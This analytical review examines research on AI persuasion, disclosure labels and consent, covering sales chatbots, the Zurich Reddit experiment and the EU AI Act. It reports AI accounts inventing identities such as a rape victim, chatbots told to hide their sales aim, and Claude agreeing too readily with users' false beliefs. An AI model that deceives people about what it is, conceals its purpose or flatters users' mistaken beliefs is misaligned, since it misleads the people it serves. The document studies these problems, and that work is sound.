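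The true split could be quite different, because customers chose whether to stay. Disclosure must have put off those who stayed even more than calculated if they were the customers who most wanted a loan, and less if keen borrowers were especially likely to hang up. Luo and colleagues report that their result holds up after allowing for hang-ups, so some customers probably did listen and refuse. Customers were also curt with the disclosed chatbot, and someone who gives one-word answers may hear only part of the offer.

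The timing of the disclosure helps to distinguish leaving the conversation from resisting the sales pitch. Customers who learned they had dealt with an AI only after deciding bought almost as often as those who dealt with the best human callers, but the disclosure came too late to affect their decision. Luo and colleagues recommend late disclosure to limit the damage to sales. Customers told after the sales talk but before deciding provide a more useful comparison. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, suggests that one group was told at that point. Leeuwis reports that disclosure at the end of the conversation led to fewer sales than disclosure after the decision, but does not say how many fewer.

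The researchers attribute the lost sales to prejudice, because customers thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic only when they knew it was a chatbot. That may be right, but a customer who declines to borrow more money under a 24-hour deadline is not necessarily making a mistake. Customers with more experience of AI were less put off, so the same disclosure might reduce sales by less today.

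### Truck drivers and Kickstarter backers

A similar experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice chatbot call 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11 per cent. The drivers may have been more patient because the calls could bring them work. The study also measured responses rather than purchases, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

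*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports that adding interjections and filler words to make a chatbot sound more human lengthened conversations by about 25 per cent and increased drivers' stated willingness to accept an order by about 10 per cent. The additions still improved results when the chatbot also identified itself as an AI. A company could therefore disclose its AI and regain some of the influence lost through disclosure by having it speak more like a person.

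Since August 2023, Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to creative projects, has required creators to explain how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with other projects, before and after the rule came in. They estimate that the rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8 per cent and the number of backers by 23.9 per cent. These figures imply that the average pledge also fell by about a fifth.

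Kickstarter did not choose at random which projects had to disclose, so the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that turned backers against AI in the second half of 2023. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by searching for keywords, so the disclosure rule may also have changed which projects they found, by making reluctant creators mention AI for the first time. Backers also learned how a product was made, which is different from learning that they are talking to a machine on the phone.

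Projects lost less if their disclosures were detailed and seemed authentic, and more if the tone was very positive. In follow-up experiments, very positive disclosures made people more suspicious that the creator was misrepresenting the AI. Wang and Liang also cite research finding that disclosing AI use in short videos made people more willing to engage, particularly if they thought the AI was capable.

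### Testing a label that companies must use

California and the European Union now require many chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but no published field experiment seems to isolate the effect of these labels. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested AI sales agents on real shopping sites, and both agents it compared identified themselves in the greeting. The paper describes its results as "net of honest disclosure", meaning that any sales gains came despite the label. Without an unlabelled AI for comparison, the trial cannot show how the label affected sales or whether it helped shoppers choose better.

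Such a comparison is harder once a label is compulsory, because a company cannot lawfully omit it for a random half of its customers. Researchers can still vary the wording. *Justification for AI Use* (2025), a trial registered by researchers at the University of Cologne, compares a neutral introduction to automated customer-service calls with a reworded one to see whether the new wording improves customers' engagement. However, customers may stay on the line longer without being any better at judging what they hear.

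### AI accounts on r/changemyview

In the sales calls, some customers learned that they were talking to a machine. Researchers at the University of Zurich placed AI accounts in the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling anyone. The forum has almost four million members, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment leads them to reconsider, they award it a "delta".

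The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) covers November 2024 to March 2025, when the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports a total of about 1,700 comments. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The researchers trained the third version on comments that had won deltas, so that it would write like a successful member of the forum.

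For each post, the AI drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the account usually posted it after about 15 minutes. Some comments included invented life stories. The forum's moderators said that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

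The personalised comments won deltas 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent and those in the forum's style 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. Personal details made no clear difference, and imitating the forum's style seems to have made the AI less persuasive.

The experiment became known because the researchers emailed the forum's moderators about it. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, apologised, and argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. In late April 2025 the moderators told the forum's members and complained to the university. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, judging the risks minimal. Reddit suspended the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". After Reddit announced formal legal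 demands, the university said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### How much the Reddit figures show

The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the draft. The researchers randomised which AI version replied, but not whether a person or an AI replied. Human members chose which posts to answer, and the 3 per cent figure includes all their hasty replies. The AI avoided posts that required recent knowledge and submitted only the best of 16 attempts. Comparing the AI with individual members who commented often is fairer, although they also chose which posts to answer. By that measure, the personalised version still did better than about 99 per cent of them.

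The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If people tend to delete a post when the discussion goes badly, the remaining posts make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The deletions probably do not explain the whole result. If the three versions had about equal numbers of posts, the AI received roughly 70 deltas. Even if it received none on the deleted posts, 70 deltas would be 6.6 per cent of all the posts, more than twice the human figure.

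A delta is also an odd measure of unnoticed influence, because people award it when they realise that a comment has affected them. If a comment shifted a poster's opinion unnoticed, the poster would have awarded no delta and the researchers would have counted the comment as a failure. These posters had influence awareness, and they knew the commenter wanted to change their minds because they had asked for that, but they lacked identity awareness.

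The experiment also cannot show whether the deception made the comments more persuasive, because none of the AI accounts disclosed that they were AI. A label might have made little difference to a general argument about teachers' pay, but it would have mattered much more to a comment that began "I am a sexual assault survivor", because the claimed experience was part of the evidence and nobody had had it. The draft does not report separate results for comments with invented life stories.

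In the draft, the researchers write that users "never raised concerns" that the comments came from an AI. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, since the researchers never asked them. Ho reports, however, that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts, meaning that it hid their posts without telling them. The bans may have been a response to spam-like behaviour rather than to AI writing.

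Outsiders cannot settle these questions without the data. The draft is a short summary written while the experiment was still running, and the researchers withdrew public access to it soon after the dispute began. The draft makes it plausible that AI comments can persuade unpaid users of a real forum who believe they are arguing with a person. The claim that AI comments are three to six times as persuasive as people's needs much better evidence.

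### What users approved of and what they regretted

Researchers can also study influence in conversations that people start themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations and checked them for what the researchers call disempowerment, a risk that users would come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values.

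Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Usually the AI agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, for example that relatives were spying on them, rather than inventing the falsehood itself. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

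The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They gave much lower ratings to conversations in which they had acted on the AI's advice in a way that did not reflect their values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, and a typical comment was "It wasn't me". Most people in a similar group who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them.

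The study gives less support than it seems to for the conclusion that people notice when an AI has led them to act badly but not when it has misled them. The researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who say they regret taking advice will tend to rate it poorly. The researchers would not have counted someone who sent a message that didn't sound like them and never mentioned it again.

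The users with false beliefs also knew that they were talking to an AI and that it had affected what they thought. Some thanked Claude, with comments such as "you've opened my eyes". They did not know that it was wrong. They would have learned nothing from a label identifying it as an AI, and a disclosure of its purpose would have revealed no hidden aim, because no one had given it one.

Sharma and colleagues regard their estimates of actual harm as lower bounds, because people may regret something later without returning to tell the chatbot. But because these events are so rare, even a low rate of false positives could noticeably inflate the estimates. The AI models found signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 720. If they wrongly flagged only two in every 10,000 harmless conversations, about 300 of those cases would be mistakes. More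 than 95 per cent of the models' severity ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, which still leaves room for error.

The study also has no comparison group. A user who already believed her family was watching her might have become just as convinced by talking to a friend or searching the web. Many of the worst conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and the user's claims grew more elaborate as the AI kept agreeing. Few laboratory experiments last long enough for this to happen. But without random assignment, the pattern could mean that agreement strengthens people's beliefs, or that people whose beliefs are already growing stronger talk for longer.

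### Real consequences, but little about awareness

Some field experiments combine random assignment with real consequences. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave some households access to a chatbot that could help them appeal against their property tax. Access raised the share who appealed without hiring an agent from 41.4 to 50.5 per cent. Since 78 per cent of those with access used the chatbot, it raised that share among its users by about 12 percentage points, assuming that the offer alone had no effect. The chatbot substantially influenced a decision about money, but people had sought its help, and the researchers' evidence suggests that it improved their judgement.

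Field records can also show whether an effect lasts. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to people who were late with loan repayments. AI callers recovered less money than humans did, and replacing them with humans after six days closed much of the gap. A year later, however, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. The researchers suggest that a promise made to an AI may feel less binding. Because the study compared AI with human callers, it does not show how much the difference depended on borrowers realising which they were talking to.

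Records of repayments, appeals and purchases show what people did, and transcripts show what the AI told them, but neither shows whether a borrower thought the caller was human or whether a shopper felt steered. For *Selling in the Wild*, auditors read thousands of conversations to check how the sales agents had behaved, but they could not tell that a customer felt pressured if the customer never mentioned it.

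Companies could ask customers afterwards whether they saw the AI notice, but they would also need to ask a comparison group who were shown no notice. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people whether they had seen an AI label before their chat, 29.5 per cent of those who had seen no label said yes. If 30 per cent of a shop's customers said they remembered its AI notice, the shop could not assume that any of them had read it.

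## Informed consent and the rules on disclosure

Nobody asked the Reddit members or the loan customers whether they would let a machine try to persuade them. Doctors and scientists normally need people's informed consent. This safeguard is harder to apply to AI, because people may not notice the influence they are agreeing to, and because asking for consent can remove its effect.

### What consent would require

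The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics written for the US government, divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, under which a person consents if she "with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others, intentionally authorizes" what is done.

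To give informed consent, people need to know both that they are talking to an AI and what its purpose is. A shopper who knows she is talking to an AI, but not that it is promoting a sponsor's books, has agreed to the conversation but not to the sales pitch.

Giving people a notice does not ensure that they understand it. According to Beskow's (2015) summary of the Belmont Report, people need time to absorb the information and ask questions, and researchers must make sure they have understood it, especially if the risks are serious. Some people who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's purpose disclosure did not remember it afterwards, and others may have assumed it applied to someone else.

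People are free to refuse an AI only if they learn about it early enough to avoid it and have a reasonable alternative. If a bank offers help only through a chatbot, a customer may know exactly what the chatbot is for and still have no real choice about using it.

Influence awareness is different, because nobody can know beforehand how much a conversation will influence them. Consent doesn't require that knowledge. A smoker might ask an app to steer her away from cigarettes without telling her when or how, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking a placebo. She would be consenting to unnoticed influence, and her consent could be valid if she knew the direction and risks of that influence. But consent normally includes a right to stop, which is less useful to someone who can't tell that her opinions are changing.

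### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026). Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and therefore about how much a disclosure notice can do to prevent it.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately changes someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion and coercion are usually open. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it makes them healthier or richer, because it leads them to act for reasons they have not recognised as their own. A large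 enough benefit, such as saving a life, can still justify it.

Under this definition, the AI facilitator that shifted money away from a women's charity was not manipulating anyone, because nobody intended the shift. The chatbot that talked down unsponsored books fits the definition much better. An AI that poses as a human expert and presents true facts is harder to classify. Susser and his co-authors count deception as a kind of manipulation, but if the facts alone changed people's minds, the lie about who was speaking had no influence.

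Susser and colleagues also argue that once people know about an influence, they can weigh it like any other consideration, but the experiments give reasons to doubt this. Investors who felt a chatbot's influence still changed their rankings, and people followed sources they knew were unreliable. Openness might therefore end the manipulation, by definition, but leave much of the influence in place. Susser and colleagues accept that merely notifying people is not enough, and think people also need to know who is trying to manipulate them, how and why. They think a short notice will omit some of this and a long one will overwhelm readers.

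Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that manipulation can be entirely open. In one of his examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, an online marketing expert knows exactly why she is seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She tries to ignore them, but starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

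Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's flattery stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it. Whether he is manipulating her would then depend on how alert she is, and a customer who could have noticed but didn't would seem partly to blame. Governments might also conclude that they should educate the public rather than restrict the manipulators.

On Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence, which means trying to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons they have to do so. By that definition, a company that tells its chatbot to sell the sponsored book by whatever works is manipulating its customers, even if the book carries a label.

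This account has a practical advantage with AI, because companies write down their chatbots' instructions and a regulator could read them. But people can write the same instructions for different reasons. One campaign might tell its chatbot to use facts because facts help voters decide, and another because facts win votes. On Klenk's account only the second is manipulating, and a regulator could not tell from the instructions which campaign was which. The account also counts parents who distract a toddler as manipulating. Klenk accepts this, and suspects that manipulation is often permissible, so showing that a chatbot manipulates people would not show that it wrongs them.

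In a theory published in 2025, Noggle focuses instead on what happens to the person being manipulated. He argues that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a misplaced focus. Pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent gives in to nagging. The theory covers both hidden and open manipulation. Critics question whether pressure always works this way, and whether "mistake" captures how violated people feel when they find out they were manipulated.

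On this view, a notice helps if it prevents the mistake. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose can do this for someone who assumes the chatbot chose its facts impartially. But a warning that makes her distrust good evidence replaces one mistake with another.

### Influence that nobody asks permission for

People constantly influence one another unnoticed and without asking for consent. A surgeon who says an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate will probably persuade more patients than one who says 10 per cent die, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to give one first. Job applicants dress up for interviews to make an impression that has little to do with how they will work.

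The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophers who defend some of this influence. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that a rational person would not always object to manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because it eases awkwardness and helps people get along. Klenk and a co-author argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so the claim that online manipulation reduces autonomy needs testing.

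Noggle's entry uses an example to answer the argument that influence is unavoidable. Passengers on a packed subway train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out the door. Similarly, a chatbot has to list books in some order, but its owner does not have to put the sponsor's books first.

The example shows that deliberate influence needs a better excuse than "some influence was inevitable", but not that it needs consent, because the applicant chose her suit deliberately too. More useful here is Patricia Greenspan's suggestion, also described in the entry, that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Interviewers expect applicants to dress up, and customers expect sales assistants to praise the stock. But someone who asks an AI assistant for a recommendation may expect impartial advice.

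This supports a narrower and more practical rule than requiring consent to every influence. Companies would need permission when their AI departs from what users reasonably expect of it. The rule's weakness is that expectations change. If every shopping chatbot favoured its sponsors, customers would eventually expect it, and companies would no longer need to ask.

AI may also differ from a persuasive friend in scale. Susser and colleagues point out that digital systems can gather data on each person's weaknesses and adapt to them automatically. That is a reason for stricter rules, although the evidence is mixed on whether personal details make AI more persuasive.

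### Agreeing in advance to hidden bots

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots won more cooperation when people mistook them for humans. A bot cannot ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because asking reveals that it is a bot. The researchers suggest that people could instead agree on a general policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances.

They compare this to the blind auditions that orchestras introduced to reduce discrimination, in which musicians play out of the jury's sight. They also note where the comparison fails. Blind auditions make hiring both fairer and more effective, but nobody owes fairness to a bot, and hiding that it is a bot may disrespect the people who deal with it. Another difference is that the jurors know the musicians are hidden from them, while someone who mistakes a bot for a person doesn't know that anything is hidden.

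Under US research rules, some low-risk behavioural studies that deceive people can be exempt from the usual requirements, but only if participants agree beforehand that the researchers will mislead them or leave them unaware of the study's nature or purpose. This seems reasonable because each participant agrees individually to a short, low-risk study. A policy adopted by majority vote, however, would also deceive the people who voted against it.

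A gaming site could come closer to informed consent by asking new members to accept that some players may be bots. But this would have the usual problems of online terms, which Susser reviews in the case of privacy. Most people don't read them, those who do often can't judge what they mean, and refusing may mean giving up the service.

The policy might also eliminate the benefit that justified it. Suppose that half of all partners are bots, and that labelling any partner as a bot lowers cooperation with them by ten percentage points. The figures from the experiment then imply that people cooperate about 46 per cent of the time with labelled humans and 41 per cent with labelled bots, an average of 43.5. If the labels are removed but the policy is published, and people think each partner is equally likely to be a human or a bot, they might reduce their cooperation by five points instead of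 ten. They would then cooperate 41 per cent of the time with humans and 46 per cent with bots. The average would still be 43.5, because the policy would only have moved half of the penalty from bots to humans.

Hidden bots would then raise cooperation only if people forgot the policy, underestimated the number of bots or cooperated with partners who might be bots as much as with known humans. Only the last is compatible with informed consent. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues could not test it, because they told every participant either that the partner was definitely a human or that it was definitely a bot.

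The case for a disclosure policy also depends on the stakes. *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019) quotes Talal Rahwan, who led the study, as saying that "a blanket policy may not always be optimal". The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hopes for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Both might accept a hidden bot in a colouring game, but one selling loans would fail Mittelstadt's minimum standard.

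### Consent in a group

If one person invites an AI into a group chat, her consent does not cover the others. Requiring everyone to agree would protect each member, but becomes impractical as groups grow. If each person has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of three-person groups would agree unanimously, but only 17 per cent of 17-person groups would. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it imposes the AI on those who object.

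People who don't consent to an AI participant could leave, but this is much easier on a public forum than in a class or a team at work. Phone recording raises a similar problem. Some US states let one person on a call record it, while others, including California, generally require everyone on a confidential call to consent. The case for asking everyone seems at least as strong for an AI participant, since the AI can change what people say as well as store it.

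Even unanimous consent would not cover everyone affected. In Shirado and Christakis's game, bots changed the behavior of players who had no direct link to them. The charities had no say in whether an AI joined the groups that divided the money, and someone who reads an essay written with slanted autocomplete has not agreed to the slant. The person who adds an AI to a group can at least tell every member before it joins, explain its instructions, and let them hold some discussions without it.

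### Deception in research

Researchers who study unnoticed influence often can't tell participants the purpose of an experiment without spoiling it. The Belmont Report allows them to withhold information if doing so is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants where appropriate.

Yan and colleagues followed this model. In the debriefing, they explained the reasons for the deception and gave participants contact details for support. They report that nobody complained. This is mildly reassuring, but people who felt tricked may not have bothered to complain.

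Debriefing tells people what happened to them and is also supposed to repair any harm. It can inform people without repairing the harm, as seems to have happened in the experiment with slanted autocomplete. So researchers can't rely on debriefing to make a risky deception acceptable, and have to show that the risk was small to begin with.

That depends largely on how long the effect lasts. A shift of half a point on a five-point scale may be trivial if it fades by the evening, but more serious if it lasts until the person votes. Most of the experiments did not measure this. Researchers could choose topics on which a lasting change would do little harm, measure opinions again after the debriefing and a few weeks later, and let people withdraw their data once they know the truth. They could also tell participants at the start that the study will mislead them in some way, although this may make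 them more suspicious.

None of this would excuse the Reddit experiment, whose subjects had not agreed to take part in any study. Other members also read the AI comments, and an apology to the forum could not reach everyone those comments had influenced.

### What a notice is for

If an AI label leaves persuasion unchanged, it doesn't protect people from it, but it may still serve other purposes. It can show respect by letting people know they are dealing with an AI, whatever they then decide. It can also let them leave, as more than half of the loan customers did when the chatbot identified itself at the start.

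Most experiments can't measure that second benefit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required people to exchange two rounds of messages with the chatbot before they could continue. After that, people who had seen the purpose disclosure wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0). The disclosure therefore did not work by driving people away. But these were paid participants, whereas voters can ignore an unsolicited message from a campaign.

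Susser argues that privacy notices are valuable even if they don't make consent meaningful. They can give people a rough idea of what is happening, help them protect themselves in other ways and alert them to rights they may want to use. Regulators and campaigners can read the notices that customers skip. Writing a notice can also change a company's behaviour. When a 1999 US law required financial firms to describe how they shared customers' data, many examined their practices properly for the first time and decided to change some of them.

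A purpose disclosure could work similarly. A shop that had to publish its chatbot's instructions might remove an order to criticise unsponsored products, which would protect even customers who never read the disclosure. But companies could publish misleading versions of the instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it.

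Notices can do harm if companies treat them as permission, as some of Cain's advisers seem to have done. A company might also argue that customers who saw its warning have only themselves to blame. Susser therefore wants notices to accompany rules that ban the worst practices.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has such a rule. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

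- They use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These techniques aim to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

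The Act's introductory text also covers people who are aware of a technique but are still deceived by it or cannot resist it, so manipulation does not have to be hidden. This is closer to Klenk's view than to Susser's. The text does not treat common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, as harmful manipulation in themselves. Consent plays only a small part, mainly in an exception for lawful medical treatment such as psychotherapy.

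The ban requires significant harm, so it doesn't cover most of the influence in these experiments. The persuasive bookselling chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, but ending up with a slightly different novel is hardly significant harm. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if a chatbot used the same sales talk to sell loans that people can't afford. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission says that a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm. The ban therefore targets harmful results and does not give people a general right to notice or refuse influence.

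Proving that an AI changed a decision may be difficult when the victims haven't noticed and don't complain. But the Act covers groups as well as individuals, so a regulator could test a suspect chatbot by randomly assigning people to use either it or a neutral version. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

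### The duty to reveal an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A company would break this rule if it followed Luo and colleagues' advice to reveal that the seller is a chatbot only after the customer has decided whether to buy.

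The duty to disclose does not apply when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. This exception might have covered Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, which nearly everyone recognised as an AI without a label. The duty matters most where people would otherwise mistake the AI for a person, as in a sales call or a group of strangers.

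Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The requirement does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An article written with slanted autocomplete could therefore appear without a label, even though the AI may have shifted the human author's opinions.

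The Act doesn't cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it doesn't necessarily prevent researchers from hiding that a teammate is an AI. Researchers would still need to satisfy their ethics committees and comply with other laws.

### Political advertising as a model

Neither of these articles requires a company to state what its chatbot is trying to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900. Political advertisements must be labelled as such and name their sponsors. If the advertiser uses personal data to target them, recipients must also be able to learn the main criteria and logic used to select them. The regulation generally allows such targeting online only if people have explicitly consented to the use of their data for political advertising.

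The regulation was not written for chatbots, but an equivalent notice could name the campaign behind a chatbot, the policy it supports and any personal details it uses. Such a notice would reveal less than the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, so it might reduce the chatbot's influence less.

Such a rule would also apply to truthful campaigns. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people and build support for their policies, and that a purpose disclosure would make those chatbots less persuasive too. Respect for the listener may justify that loss of persuasiveness, but anyone writing a rule only to protect people from false beliefs would have to take it into account.

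### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly regulated identity, and their laws differ in when a chatbot has to reveal itself.

| Law | Main duty to disclose |
|---|---|
| California, bots (in force since 2019) | A bot may not mislead people online about being artificial in order to deceive them about its message and so win a sale or a vote |
| Utah, consumer AI (2024, amended 2025) | A business's AI must identify itself if a customer clearly asks; some licensed professionals must disclose high-risk uses at the start |
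| Maine, chatbots in trade (2025) | Businesses must tell consumers about a chatbot that could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human |
| New York, AI companions (2025) | Users must get a notice at the start, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| California, companion chatbots (2026) | Users must get a notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human; known minors also get a reminder every three hours |

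California's older law covers only online bots that seek a sale or a vote, and it requires an intention to deceive people about the content of the message as well as the sender. It would not apply to a chatbot that sells loans by phone, or to AI accounts that argue about school uniforms on a forum.

Utah's rule for ordinary businesses depends on customers being suspicious enough to ask whether they are talking to an AI. It would cover a sales chatbot that denied being an AI, but it doesn't help customers who never think to ask.

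Most people who use a companion app probably know that it is an AI, so the reminders every three hours in the companion laws are unlikely to reduce its influence much. They might still interrupt a long conversation and give the user a chance to stop, and California's reminder to minors must also suggest taking a break. Both states also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, so the laws do not rely on disclosure alone.

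Utah has gone further for mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, they may advertise a product during a conversation only if they clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business connection. The user sees this purpose disclosure while deciding what to do with the advice. But like the "Sponsored" labels on books, it doesn't show whether the chatbot has undersold the alternatives.
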